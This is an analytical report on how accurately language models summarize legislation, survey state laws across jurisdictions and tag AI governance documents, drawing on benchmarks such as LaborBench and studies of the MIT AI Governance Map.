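In an early review, Plural, a company that tracks state bills, had its policy experts evaluate a first round of machine summaries, including those of three Minnesota bills on a Juneteenth holiday, conversion therapy and the taxation of Social Security benefits (Plural Policy, 2023). The main error they found was confusing the bill with existing law. State bills often reprint current law with the proposed changes marked in it, and the model sometimes presented existing law as the proposal. This error misstates a provision's legal status, and it's hard to spot because every provision in the summary does appear in the bill.

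Giving the model only the changed words didn't solve the problem. In Plural's example, raising a minimum wage from $12 to $15 may change a single character, which doesn't show what the number refers to without the surrounding text. Plural then found a combination of models and prompts that identified most changes correctly, though it published no error rate for either round. California's human-written summaries avoid the confusion by describing existing law first, then what the bill would change. A tracker could ask for the same structure in its prompt.

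The models of early 2023 are now several generations old, so Plural's results are mainly of historical interest. The Congressional Research Service trial is much larger and more recent. It tested six models on about 1,000 bills over two years, according to FedScoop. Legis1 puts the number of summaries at 3,000, so fewer than 90 were good enough. If both figures are right, the average bill was summarized by about three of the six models.

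To pass, a draft had to meet the service's standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. CRS hasn't published how many drafts failed each standard. Even those counts wouldn't show how often the models left out something important, because one reviewer could count an omission against accuracy and another against relevance.

The service hasn't named the models, so their ages are also unclear. It was already working on five in March 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress* (2024), and Robert Newlen, then its interim director, hoped to use them soon. At least some of the six therefore probably date from 2024 or earlier. Donfried, the current director, has asked for $1.6 million a year, partly to upgrade to more specialized models. She told the Committee on House Administration that with funding for a new platform, the service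 could train a model on legislative data.

Models probably improved between the CRS test and Chen and colleagues' tests, but the 3% from the first and the scores of nearly 90 from the second can't be compared directly because they measure different things. If a summary contains 20 checkable points and a model gets each right 90% of the time, only about 12% of its summaries will be free of errors. The rest of the gap presumably comes from older models, stricter standards or both. CRS should provide a better comparison, since it planned to spend all of fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, evaluating ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot.

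### Submissions to a parliament and scientific papers

In early 2024 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the country's corporate regulator, ran a small trial with Amazon Web Services to compare human and machine summaries of five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into the audit and consulting industries. The regulator's staff wrote one set, and Llama 2, an open model Meta had released in July 2023, produced the other. Assessors who hadn't been told that AI was involved gave the human summaries 81% of the available points and the machine summaries 47%. They found that the machine summaries missed nuance and context, left out relevant points and sometimes contained incorrect information.

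The documents were similar to those a policy tracker handles, and the comparison with ordinary staff work was fair. But submissions consist of arguments and recommendations, so the trial didn't test whether a model preserves exemptions and definitions. It also used only five documents and a model that was weak even for its time, whose largest version had 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The 47% is therefore a poor guide to what a current model would score, though the trial would be easy to repeat.

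Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, studied a much larger sample, comparing 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for one distortion, conclusions broader than those in the original. For example, a paper might report that a treatment was effective in the patients studied, and the summary might state that the treatment is effective. Three of the models, DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in machine summaries as in summaries written by people.

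Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies didn't help and appeared to make the problem worse. The newer models in the study also tended to overgeneralize more than the older ones. All the models tested came out by early 2025, so this trend may not have continued.

Scientific papers and statutes both contain limits on scope that can be lost in a summary, because these limits make sentences longer and less interesting. A model that turns "in these patients" into a general claim might also turn "developers with revenue above $100 million" into "AI developers". The error rates for summaries of scientific papers don't apply directly to statutes, since a legal definition is usually more explicit than a scientist's caveat and a prompt can tell the model to look for it.

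### Political slant

A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still favor one side through what it includes. At the June 2026 hearing on CRS, several members of Congress raised the possibility of partisan chatbot responses, and CRS included objectivity among the standards in its trial. However, the published studies of slant mostly concern news and debates.

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) is the test closest to legislation. It measured how much of each speaker's contribution to a debate the machine summary kept. The models favored some positions in the speaking order over others. With methods that covered all parts of a debate more evenly, Microsoft's Phi-4 and all the Claude models tested also represented left-of-center parties better than others. Much of this advantage arose because the summaries included more of what those parties' speakers had said and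 left out more of what other speakers had said.

*When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral* (2024) found a similar tendency in 20,344 news summaries on five contested issues, such as abortion and gun control. When the prompt specified no political orientation, several leading models of the time leaned liberal, though how much varied by model and issue. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) studied framing more generally, meaning the way selective emphasis shapes how readers interpret an event. Across 27 models, they often found more framing in machine summaries of news than in human ones. They used mainly models to label the framing and checked those labels against 320 examples labeled by experts. Framing doesn't have to be partisan, and summaries about science and public health had some of the highest rates.

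Summaries of bills are likely to be slanted because a bill's title and findings usually give only the sponsor's side. A summary that repeats a bill's promise to "protect innovation" will favor the party that wrote the bill, even if the model has no political leaning. None of these three studies could detect this kind of slant. A simple test would be to give a model two versions of a bill with the same operative text, one with findings written by supporters and the other with findings written by opponents, and compare the summaries. Changing only the sponsor's party would separately test whether the model treats the parties differently.

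Results for one model may not apply to another. Chen and colleagues ran a political neutrality test that covered more than summaries. Scores ranged from 31.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 97.3 for Thomson Reuters' own model. Thomson Reuters built its model by further training Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which scored 51.5, so further training can change this behavior a great deal. A tracker that switches models could therefore change the slant of its summaries without intending to.

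### Which errors persist in newer models

The best available comparison of omissions and inventions comes from conversations. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) scored summaries of interviews, meetings, medical consultations and other exchanges on completeness, conciseness and faithfulness to the source. The results for three models from 2025 were:

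| Model | Completeness, all conversations | Faithfulness, all conversations | Completeness, meetings | Faithfulness, meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.7 | 96.4 | 80.7 | 98.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4 | 96.0 | 61.6 | 97.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 68.9 | 93.9 | 55.0 | 96.3 |

All three models left out much more than they got wrong. They also differed far more in completeness than in faithfulness, so choosing a better model mainly reduced omissions. The faithfulness scores count distortion and fabrication together.

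GPT-5 achieved some of its completeness in meeting summaries by writing less concisely, scoring 63.6 on conciseness compared with 71.5 for the Qwen model. A tracker that limits its summaries to one paragraph leaves a model less room to do this. This is one reason to expect omissions to outlast the other errors. A more capable model can in principle stop making false statements, but no model can fit every qualification in a long bill into 100 words, so it has to predict which ones readers will need.

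The pattern is less clear in Chen and colleagues' tests of long research reports, which include several models from 2026. On tax questions, GPT-5.4 scored 0.88 for factuality and 0.66 for completeness, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.88 and 0.77. On legal questions, both models scored higher for completeness than for factuality, with GPT-5.4 at 0.76 for factuality and 0.85 for completeness, and Opus 4.8 at 0.86 and 0.89. Factuality in these tests meant that the cited sources supported the claims, which is harder to achieve in a report drawing on many documents than in a summary of one bill. The reports were also less constrained by length.

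Omission is the error most likely to persist in short summaries of bills, although the evidence is indirect. Fabrication seems to be the least common error when a model is given the full text. Distortion is the hardest to judge, because the only study here that measured one form of it across model generations, by Peters and Chin-Yee, found it getting worse. Neither Plural nor CRS has published separate rates for the three errors, and the BillSum scores don't separate them either.

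## Tests of finding and comparing laws across jurisdictions

A test of bill summaries gives the model the right bill, but a policy tracker also has to find it. People often use trackers to ask about many laws at once, such as which states require companies to report AI incidents. Lawyers call the answer a statutory survey. Readers are even less likely to notice a missing state in a survey than a missing exemption in a summary, since nothing on the page leads them to that state's law.

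The most detailed test of AI-written surveys is about unemployment insurance. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state law and compared their answers with a survey by government lawyers. In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection for relevant passages and a language model bases its answer on them.

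### A fifty-state survey with an official answer key

Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, built a benchmark called LaborBench from the US Department of Labor's tables comparing the states' unemployment insurance laws. The tables run to about 200 pages, and about half a dozen lawyers spend roughly six months on them. Hariri and Ho turned the column headings of the 2023 edition into questions and the entries into answers. One question is whether people in a given state can choose to have state income tax withheld from their benefits.

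Unemployment insurance is a joint federal and state program, so the states must address largely the same issues, but they use different terms and put definitions and exceptions in different places. AI laws vary in the same ways, and their vocabulary probably varies more because they have no federal model to follow. A tool that does well on LaborBench could therefore do worse on AI laws.

Two of the tools, Westlaw AI from Thomson Reuters and Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, are commercial. STARA, the Statutory Research Assistant, is an academic tool that Afane and colleagues' group helped develop. It splits a state's code into provisions and attaches to each one the definitions, cross-references and parent provisions it depends on. To reduce computing costs, a keyword filter then discards provisions that look irrelevant, and a language model evaluates the rest.

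Westlaw AI accepts questions of at most 300 characters, so the testers had to cut most of the background they gave the other two tools. For a question about farm workers, that background was more than 1,500 characters long and explained which differences from federal law counted. The missing background may have caused some of Westlaw AI's errors, although its customers face the same limit.

### Recall and precision in one question

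For a survey, recall (which statisticians also call sensitivity) is the share of the states with a certain law that the tool names, and precision is the share of the states it names that really have the law. Naming all fifty states gives perfect recall, and naming a single certain one gives perfect precision, so researchers often combine recall (R) and precision (P) into one score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

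One question in LaborBench is which states have an alternative base period. To qualify for benefits, people must have earned enough during a base period, typically the first four of the last five completed quarters. Those who earned too little in that period may still qualify in states that allow an alternative one, most commonly the last four completed quarters. The Labor Department listed 38 such states.

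Westlaw AI named 49 states, including 37 of the 38 on the list and 12 others. Its recall was therefore 37/38, or 0.97, and its precision was 37/49, or 0.76. The same calculation for the other tools, and for simply answering "yes" every time, gives:

| Tool | States named | Of those, on the list | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 49 | 37 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Lexis+ AI | 19 | 15 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
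| STARA | 37 | 35 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| "Yes" for every state | 50 | 38 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

Westlaw AI's recall is less impressive than it looks, because its survey listed almost every state as having an alternative base period, including all 12 that lack one. It left out only South Dakota, which does have one. Anyone who used the survey to find the states without an alternative base period would have wrongly concluded that South Dakota was the only one.

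The Labor Department's list mistakenly omitted Missouri, whose statute provides an "alternate base period". All three tools named it. STARA also named Wyoming, but wrongly. Wyoming's statute lets a state commission define a different period by regulation but doesn't itself offer claimants one. A tracker could easily make the same mistake by listing an AI law that authorizes an agency to write audit rules as an audit requirement.

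### Results on all the questions

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STARA, after corrections to the list | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| STARA, judged by the original list | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Ordinary RAG | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Westlaw AI | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Lexis+ AI | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.64 |

The row for ordinary RAG shows the best result Hariri and Ho got with five models from 2024. Measured against the official list, a tracker built from Lexis+ AI's answers would leave out about seven in ten of the laws. One built from Westlaw AI's answers would include nearly all of them, but half of its entries would be wrong.

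Afane and colleagues also make the doubtful claim that both commercial tools had a lower F1 than always answering "yes". They give the always-yes score as 0.67 in one place and 0.73 in another, and neither fits their error counts. Westlaw AI gave 596 wrong "yes" answers. Its precision was 0.50, so it gave about as many right ones, and its recall of 0.91 then implies that "yes" was correct for about 655 of the 1,647 questions. Always answering "yes" would therefore score about 0.57, lower than Westlaw AI's 0.64. The ranking of the three tools doesn't depend on this baseline.

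Westlaw AI often cited real laws on related subjects. One question was whether a state may recover overpaid food stamps by deducting them from unemployment benefits. Westlaw AI named 21 states that weren't on the list, and 20 of those answers were wrong. For Alaska, it cited provisions on child support, arrangements with other states, overpaid unemployment benefits, and debt collection within the food stamp program. A reviewer would have to look up all four to find that none authorizes the deduction.

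Lexis+ AI's answers depended on how many states the user asked about. When the testers repeated 24 of the questions for three states at a time instead of all states at once, half of the answers changed, and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. A tracker's staff could therefore test a tool on a few states, find it satisfactory, and then get less accurate results when they ask about every state.

### Real laws missing from the official list

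STARA gave 181 "yes" answers that the Labor Department's list contradicted. Afane and colleagues checked each one against the state's code and found that 135 were right, because the statute existed and the government's lawyers had left it off the list. They attributed 44 of the other 46 to faulty reasoning, and in the remaining two STARA had cited the wrong state's law.

Many of the gaps concern a state's grounds for letting people keep overpaid benefits. The list gives only financial hardship for California, but the state's code also allows a waiver when recovery would be "against equity and good conscience" or when an employer induced the overpayment. For Michigan, the lawyers missed nine provisions across 31 questions. Afane and colleagues suggest that keyword searches miss provisions with unusual wording and that relevant text is often in definitions or cross-references, where language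 models also miss things.

Some of the 135 corrections involve judgment. STARA found five states with self-employment assistance that weren't on the list. This assistance lets people start a business while drawing benefits. Two of the states had active programs, two had only a statute authorizing one, and Minnesota had much the same program under another name. Someone with a narrower definition could reasonably have left out Minnesota.

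The corrections raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%, so more than half of its apparent errors were errors in the answer key. When a benchmark uses a human compilation as its answer key, a tool loses points for correctly finding laws that the compilers missed.

The corrected figures are also flawed, because Afane and colleagues fully checked only STARA's extra answers. They didn't do the same for the commercial tools, which had too many errors or wrote answers that took too long to verify. On the three questions where they checked all the tools, 7 of STARA's 9 extra answers were right, compared with 3 of 8 for Lexis+ AI and 5 of 47 for Westlaw AI. If Westlaw AI's extra answers were right at the same rate on the other questions, its precision would rise only from 0.50 to about 0.55. The gap between the tools is therefore probably real, even though the people who measured it had a stake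 in STARA.

STARA's corrected recall of 0.89 is probably too high because the testers didn't recheck provisions that both STARA and the lawyers had missed. Nobody knows how many there are. STARA gives reviewers a citation they can check in a minute or two when it answers "yes", but nothing to check when it answers "no". Over a third of its 69 recorded misses came from two questions, apparently because the keyword filter had discarded provisions with unexpected wording before they reached the model. An AI tracker that screens bills by keyword could miss provisions in the same way.

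Other disagreements were about what the survey should cover. The Labor Department counts regulations and official interpretations, while STARA searched only statutes, so it missed rules in Utah, Oregon and Nevada that exist only in regulations or policy documents. STARA also reported a Michigan formula that is still in the code but applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000. Neither is quite a reading error. Editors of AI policy trackers have to make the same choices about executive orders, agency guidance and repealed provisions, and two good trackers will publish different counts if their editors choose differently.

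A tracker could still sensibly test a model against its human entries, as long as someone then checks the law itself wherever the two disagree and in a sample of cases where both answers were "no". STARA is fast enough to make this practical. It takes about three hours to answer one question for all fifty states, or less than an hour when several tasks run at once.

### Comparing one document with another

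A survey also has to describe how laws differ, and a model that misreads one law can report a difference that doesn't exist. Colorado and the federal government define an employer in almost identical words, as someone who employs a person on 20 days, each in a different week. In Hariri and Ho's test, Google's Gemini gave the threshold as 20 days for Colorado and 20 weeks for the federal law. Each answer might look plausible alone, but together in a table they would suggest that Colorado uses a different standard from the federal government.

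In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) studied comparisons of AI policy documents for Japan's AI Safety Institute. They paired the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda with each of nine other documents, including South Korea's framework act on AI and the American AI Action Plan of 2025. Five models compared every pair on 15 activities, such as safety evaluation and data quality. For each activity, each model summarized both documents, described the differences and gave a similarity score from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical).

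The scores varied considerably between models, even with the same prompts and settings. They differed most on content authentication (ways to identify AI-generated material), and the scores from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 were especially far apart.

Three AI safety researchers also scored two of the pairs, one comparing the British agenda with the 2023 White House executive order on AI and the other comparing it with the Action Plan. The models' scores differed from an expert's by 1 to 2 points on average. Two points separate "partial overlap" from "slight overlap". For any one expert, the closest model's average difference was 0.4 to 0.7 points smaller than the furthest model's. Comparing a model with a different expert changed its average difference by only about 0.3 points.

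In the scores published by Semitsu and colleagues, any two experts differed by about 0.8 points on average (0.6 on the executive order and 1.0 on the Action Plan), although the paper describes their agreement as high. Some of the gap between models and experts therefore reflects how vague the task is. The prompts also contained no scored examples, and adding some might have brought the models closer to the experts.

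The study probably understates the problem in another respect. All five models and the experts worked from relevant passages that ChatGPT-5.2 had already extracted from each document and sorted by activity, so none of them could have noticed if it overlooked one. Models would probably disagree more in a tracker that had each of them read the documents directly.

Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining several models, for instance by majority vote. MIT's researchers also tried five models in a pilot for their map of AI governance. Voting can remove errors that only one model makes, but errors shared by most of the models will remain.

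### Error rates of legal research tools since 2024

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known error rates for commercial legal AI. It found that research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Hallucinating here roughly means making false or unsupported claims. The tools did better than GPT-4 alone, but some of their makers had advertised them as free of hallucinations. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the companies have had more than two years to change their products.

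In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* tested ChatGPT and three specialized legal products on 200 questions about American law. The answers were about 80% accurate on average, and all four products outscored a group of lawyers working without generative AI. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that none of the market leaders took part. The test therefore doesn't show whether the tools from 2024 had improved.

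Scores were 14 points lower on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, though there were only 14 of these and ChatGPT did no worse on them. Everyone had trouble with the single fifty-state question. One product timed out, and another relied on an incomplete secondary source. ChatGPT and the lawyers gave correct and complete answers but cited only a handful of public sources, so a reader would have had to redo much of the research to check the answers.

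In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight systems on the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and a French-language national civil code. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the reference didn't support. The search method mattered as much as the model. GPT-5 made unsupported claims in 20% of its GDPR answers with one search method and 36% with another. Questions with a false premise were especially risky. An example would be asking what fine the invented incident-reporting clause imposes, when it imposes none.

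The strictest recent test is Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which grades answers all-or-nothing and also fails any whose citations don't check out. It tested 13 models released between February and June 2026 on 413 questions. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9%, although it earned 85% of the available partial credit. Without search tools it passed on only 8.7%, so its performance depended heavily on looking up the law. But more searching didn't necessarily help, since Kimi K2.6 used its tools about four times as often as Opus and passed on 15.5%.

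The models' pass rate was 20% on questions that required reconciling several authorities, a task close to comparing laws, and 30% on the rest. They missed at least one of the most important requirements in 29.5% of cases.

These percentages don't form a trend, because each study counted something different. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) comes closest to a consistent series, with rates of invented citations for eight generations of ChatGPT models. The rate didn't fall steadily, and GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. A tracker can largely avoid this error by storing the official text and linking every entry to it, but an entry could still cite the wrong provision of that text.

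### Questions about AI law itself

Several tests cover the EU AI Act. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026), the largest recent comparison of systems, tested eight systems on 110 open-ended questions about the act. Each question had up to five points that a correct answer had to include. GPT-5.4 marked the answers, and a person who reviewed 50 of its decisions agreed with all of them.

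The share of fully correct answers ranged from 63% to 90%. Four systems scored between 89% and 90%. Two were specialized products, and the other two were GPT-5.5 with either web search or passages retrieved from the act. A search-based system from early 2025 scored 71%. A recent general model with access to the text can therefore answer most questions about this law, and a specialized product may add little. Even the weakest systems' answers nearly always sounded professional, so readers could not judge accuracy by tone.

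The two questions that the systems failed most often say little about their legal knowledge. The answer key wanted a clear "no", and the systems tended to write "not necessarily", which Virgolin and colleagues concede may be a matter of the question writer's taste. Other common failures were real omissions:

| Subject of the question | What the answers tended to leave out | Failed judgments, out of 48 |
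|---|---|---|
| A contractor that rebrands an AI system and uses it to run a gas supply | The provisions on the duties of providers and deployers | 39 |
| Using sensitive personal data to detect bias | The need to comply with data protection law as well | 36 |
| Whether the act covers high-risk systems already in use before August 2026 | Systems for public authorities or certain large EU databases, which it does cover | 36 |
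| What a deployer must do about a risky system | The level of risk that triggers the duty | 30 |

Most of these are conditions or links to other provisions, the kind of content a short summary is likely to drop. The systems were also better at citing the right article than the right paragraph. GPT-5.5 with web search found 99% of the expected articles and annexes but only 90% of the more specific references. A tracker that links each claim to its source could therefore send readers to a long article and leave them to find the relevant sentence.

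The test can't measure fabrication, since an answer that included every required point and an invented fine would pass. It also uses the law as of May 1, 2026. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation with new deadlines and prohibitions, took effect that July. A system that correctly reported a new deadline could now lose marks, so anyone who reuses the questions will have to update the answers first.

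*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) tested classification instead, which is closer to tagging. A language model wrote 339 descriptions of AI systems, each designed to fit one of four risk levels, and a retrieval system then had to identify the level. It reached an F1 of 0.87 for prohibited systems and 0.85 for high-risk ones. Real cases are probably harder because they aren't written to fit a risk level.

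The act's text also doesn't define all four risk levels. Official guidance often uses the label "limited risk", and Davvetas and colleagues counted it as a correct answer in their test, but Virgolin and colleagues marked systems down for using it without explaining that it isn't a legal category. A tracker with a "limited risk" tag would have to choose between the two conventions.

Judging whether a company complies with the EU AI Act is a further step. In *Evaluating GenAI for automated EU AI Act compliance against human experts*, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) found that their system assessed risk levels and core duties well but did worse on highly technical content and questions involving several regulations.

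Published tests on American state AI acts are much harder to find, and the European results may not carry over. The AI Act is a single, heavily discussed text, and models have probably seen many explanations of it in training. A state bill from last month may have no commentary, and a state tracker has to handle hundreds of bills. A version of LaborBench for AI law could ask, for each state, whether it requires incident reports, exempts small companies or lets individuals sue. Given the Labor Department's omissions, whoever builds the test should probably check the answer key against the statutes before scoring any model.

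## The MIT map of AI governance and the study built on it

Researchers have already drawn conclusions about American AI policy from tags that a language model assigned. The tags come from the MIT AI Governance Map, a set of seven dashboards that the MIT AI Risk Initiative built on AGORA's documents. AGORA's own annotators didn't assign them. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used the tags in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* to argue that federal AI documents give finance and health care less attention than experts' ratings of those sectors would suggest. Several of the map's makers took part in the study. The initiative had earlier warned that the count for "governance failure", one of the most common tags, was unreliable because the model didn't understand the tag well enough.

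### Five models and six documents

In October 2025, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery et al., 2025) described the pilot for the map, an attempt to sort over 950 AGORA documents by risk, actor and sector. According to CSET, two of whose researchers took part, the team first compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. It then had the model it preferred, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, classify the whole collection. Hung and colleagues add that the six documents came from several American jurisdictions and that the team compared costs as well as inter-rater agreement. Neither account gives the agreement figures, so readers can't tell from them whether Claude matched the reviewers closely or merely did better than the other four models.

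Even excellent figures would be weak evidence about any single tag. Six documents and 24 risks make 144 ratings per reviewer. That may be enough to show that one model is generally better than another, but only six of those ratings concern any given risk. Assuming the team picked the documents at random, a model that got all six right could still have a true error rate of up to 39% on that risk, at the 95% confidence level. AGORA's test of its human taggers was also small, but it used 21 documents.

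Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and has released much stronger models since. A newer model might do better on the same documents, but the September 2026 study uses Sonnet 4.5's answers.

The current map scores every document from 1 to 3 on each of 24 risks and 14 sectors:

| Score | For a risk | For a sector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | The document doesn't mention the risk. | The document doesn't refer to the sector in any way. |
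| 2 (minimal) | A few sentences at most, with no specific measures | A few sentences at most, with little on how to govern AI in the sector |
| 3 (good) | Comprehensive measures with clear procedures, typically a paragraph or more | A clear description of measures, controls or obligations, typically several sentences |

### Governing AI and failing to govern it

The initiative defines governance failure as regulation and oversight that are inadequate and can't keep pace with AI. It originally built its list of risks to organize research on the dangers of AI, where a passage about regulators falling behind is fairly easy to tell from one about deepfakes. The governance failure category is much harder to apply to laws, because nearly every law in AGORA sets up some kind of governance. Words like "oversight" and "accountability" appear both in laws that create a regulator and in complaints that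 regulators have failed.

A scoring note in the rubric addresses this confusion. A document counts as covering governance failure only if it explicitly describes how governance structures might fail or become ineffective, so a description of the structures isn't enough. The note would apply to four invented provisions as follows:

| Provision | Does it cover governance failure? |
|---|---|
| "A large developer shall report a critical safety incident to the Office of Technology within 72 hours." | No. It creates a reporting duty. |
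| "The Office shall adopt a risk management framework for covered models." | No, although "risk management" could mislead a model. |
| "Existing law has not kept pace with advances in artificial intelligence." | Yes, but only briefly, so it scores 2. |
| "If the Office does not review a report within 30 days, the Inspector General shall take over the review and explain the delay to the legislature." | Yes, and it could score 3 with enough procedural detail. |

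If responding to a lack of oversight counted as addressing governance failure, the tag would fit the first two provisions and every other oversight law. It would then apply to almost every document in AGORA and no longer help anyone tell them apart.

The rubric also makes the mistake worse. A score of 3 requires comprehensive governance measures with clear procedures, which a detailed AI law usually has. A model that wrongly decides such a law concerns governance failure could therefore easily give it the top score.

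### From the pilot to the current dashboard

In its list of the pilot's preliminary findings, CSET put governance failure first among the most covered risks, ahead of security vulnerabilities and lack of transparency. An earlier dashboard, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Domains*, listed it second, with an asterisk. In the accompanying note, the initiative explained that the model's understanding of the category was "not correct enough", so it couldn't conclude that governance failure was among the most covered risks. The warning was useful because it identified exactly which result to ignore, although the category stayed in the list.

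The initiative revised the map in April 2026. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced that the map now covered over 1,000 documents and had new categories for the stages of an AI system's life, legislative status and technical scope. According to *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* in the newsletter learnbydoingwithsteven, the initiative had replaced a five-point scale with the three-point one and rewritten its prompts to make the model less overconfident. The newsletter added that the model still assigned governance failure too readily in response to broad terms such as "risk management".

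The shorter scale was unlikely to solve that problem. Merging neighboring scores removes many of the disagreements that careful raters can easily have over whether a document deserves a 3 or a 4 out of 5. But a model that confuses governance with governance failure makes a more basic mistake, because it finds a risk that the document doesn't discuss. A bill that merely creates an oversight office, for example, should get the lowest score on either scale.

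The MIT AI Risk Initiative's current risk dashboard again lists governance failure second, now without the asterisk or the old note. Further down, it warns of "over-attribution of coverage when governance-related language is present" and describes the scores as a guide to broad patterns, not precise measurements. The initiative's *Document View*, which shows the labels for individual documents, carries the same warning. The new wording is broader than the old note, perhaps rightly, since governance language could inflate other tags too. But it doesn't name governance failure, so readers have to infer that the warning probably applies there.

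Neither page includes an estimate of how often the model makes this mistake. The map's main page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, describes a systematic validation study as "ongoing" and mentions that the team uses spot-checks to improve the tool in the meantime. Spot-checks can lead to better prompts, but they produce an error rate only if the checkers choose documents at random and record the correct labels as well as the wrong ones.

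Another of the map's main findings may have a similar weakness. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Lifecycle Stages* dashboard describes a "post-hoc framing" of AI risks, meaning that documents mention risks most often at the deployment stage and the operation and monitoring stage, and less often at the data collection stage. learnbydoingwithsteven reports that the model has trouble telling those two late stages apart and often applies them too widely. Confusing one with the other wouldn't change the finding much, but applying both too widely would exaggerate it.

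### Setting 684 documents against 272 experts

Hung and colleagues used the federal part of the map, 684 documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. They measured the breadth and depth of coverage for each risk and sector. Breadth is the share of the 684 documents that mention the risk or sector, meaning they score 2 or 3 on it. Depth is the share of the documents that mention it that score 3.

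They then compared coverage with the results of a Delphi survey, in which a panel answers questions anonymously over several rounds. The panel consisted of 272 experts from 37 countries, according to TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk*. In late 2025 they rated each sector's vulnerability to each of the 24 risks, from 1 (not at all vulnerable) to 5 (extremely vulnerable). For each pair of a sector and a risk, the study subtracts coverage from vulnerability:

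gap = (v − 1)/4 − s

Here v is the experts' median rating, which the formula converts to a scale from 0 to 1, and s is the share of documents on the risk that also mention the sector. For finance and fraud, the experts' rating of 5 becomes 1. Only 20% of the documents tagged with fraud mention finance, so the gap is 0.80. A second version includes depth:

gap = (v − 1)/4 − √(s × (0.1 + 0.9d))

The new term d is the share of documents that give good coverage, among those that mention both the sector and the risk. The 0.1 keeps coverage above zero when every mention is brief. If 40% of the documents that mention both finance and fraud gave good coverage, the second gap would be about 0.70.

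To get one score per sector, the study squares the 24 gaps, averages them and takes the square root. Squaring gives extra weight to large gaps. It also removes minus signs, so a sector with more coverage than its rating suggests can score as high as a sector with less coverage than its rating suggests. That matters little for finance, which got the maximum rating on 17 of the 24 risks.

The sectors at the center of the study's argument compare as follows:

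| Sector | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 415 | 61% | 68% |
| Public administration | 392 | 57% | 69% |
| Scientific services | 392 | 57% | 41% |
| Information | 310 | 45% | 45% |
| Health care and social assistance | 170 | 25% | 39% |
| Finance and insurance | 93 | 14% | 39% |

Finance has the largest gap on breadth alone, and finance and health care have the two largest once depth is included. The depth figure for finance is close to those for health care and scientific services. Finance stands out because few documents mention it and experts rate it as highly vulnerable, not because the documents that mention it are unusually vague.

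The result for health care is less secure. When Hung and colleagues changed the 0.1 in the second formula to 0.05, health care and national security swapped ranks, which put national security in the top two. There is no reason in the laws or the experts' ratings to choose 0.1 over 0.05, or the reverse.

The study also found that most documents treat AI risks briefly. For every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it gave it good coverage. Only nine documents mentioned the risks of AI systems interacting with one another, and none mentioned the welfare or rights of AI systems.

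### How to read the gaps in finance and health care

Hung and colleagues do not equate a large gap with inadequate regulation. Banks and hospitals operate under extensive general laws, which AGORA leaves out unless they deal directly with AI. The study also excludes state and local rules, counts proposed laws along with enacted ones, and gives a narrow bill the same weight as a major executive order. Hung and colleagues note that expert ratings and document shares are measured in different units, so the scores can rank sectors but can't show how much more regulation a sector needs. They reasonably present the results as a guide to where further investigation might be useful.

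learnbydoingwithsteven reports that accurate sector classification depends heavily on explicit sector terms in the document. The model might therefore miss a bill about automated decisions on "creditworthiness" that never mentions banks or lending. Such errors would make finance look more neglected than it is, which would make the study's main finding look stronger.

Even an accurate finance tag could mislead readers. A ban on AI voice scams protects a bank's customers whether or not it mentions banks. The 20% figure for fraud therefore doesn't mean the other 80% of documents leave the finance sector exposed.

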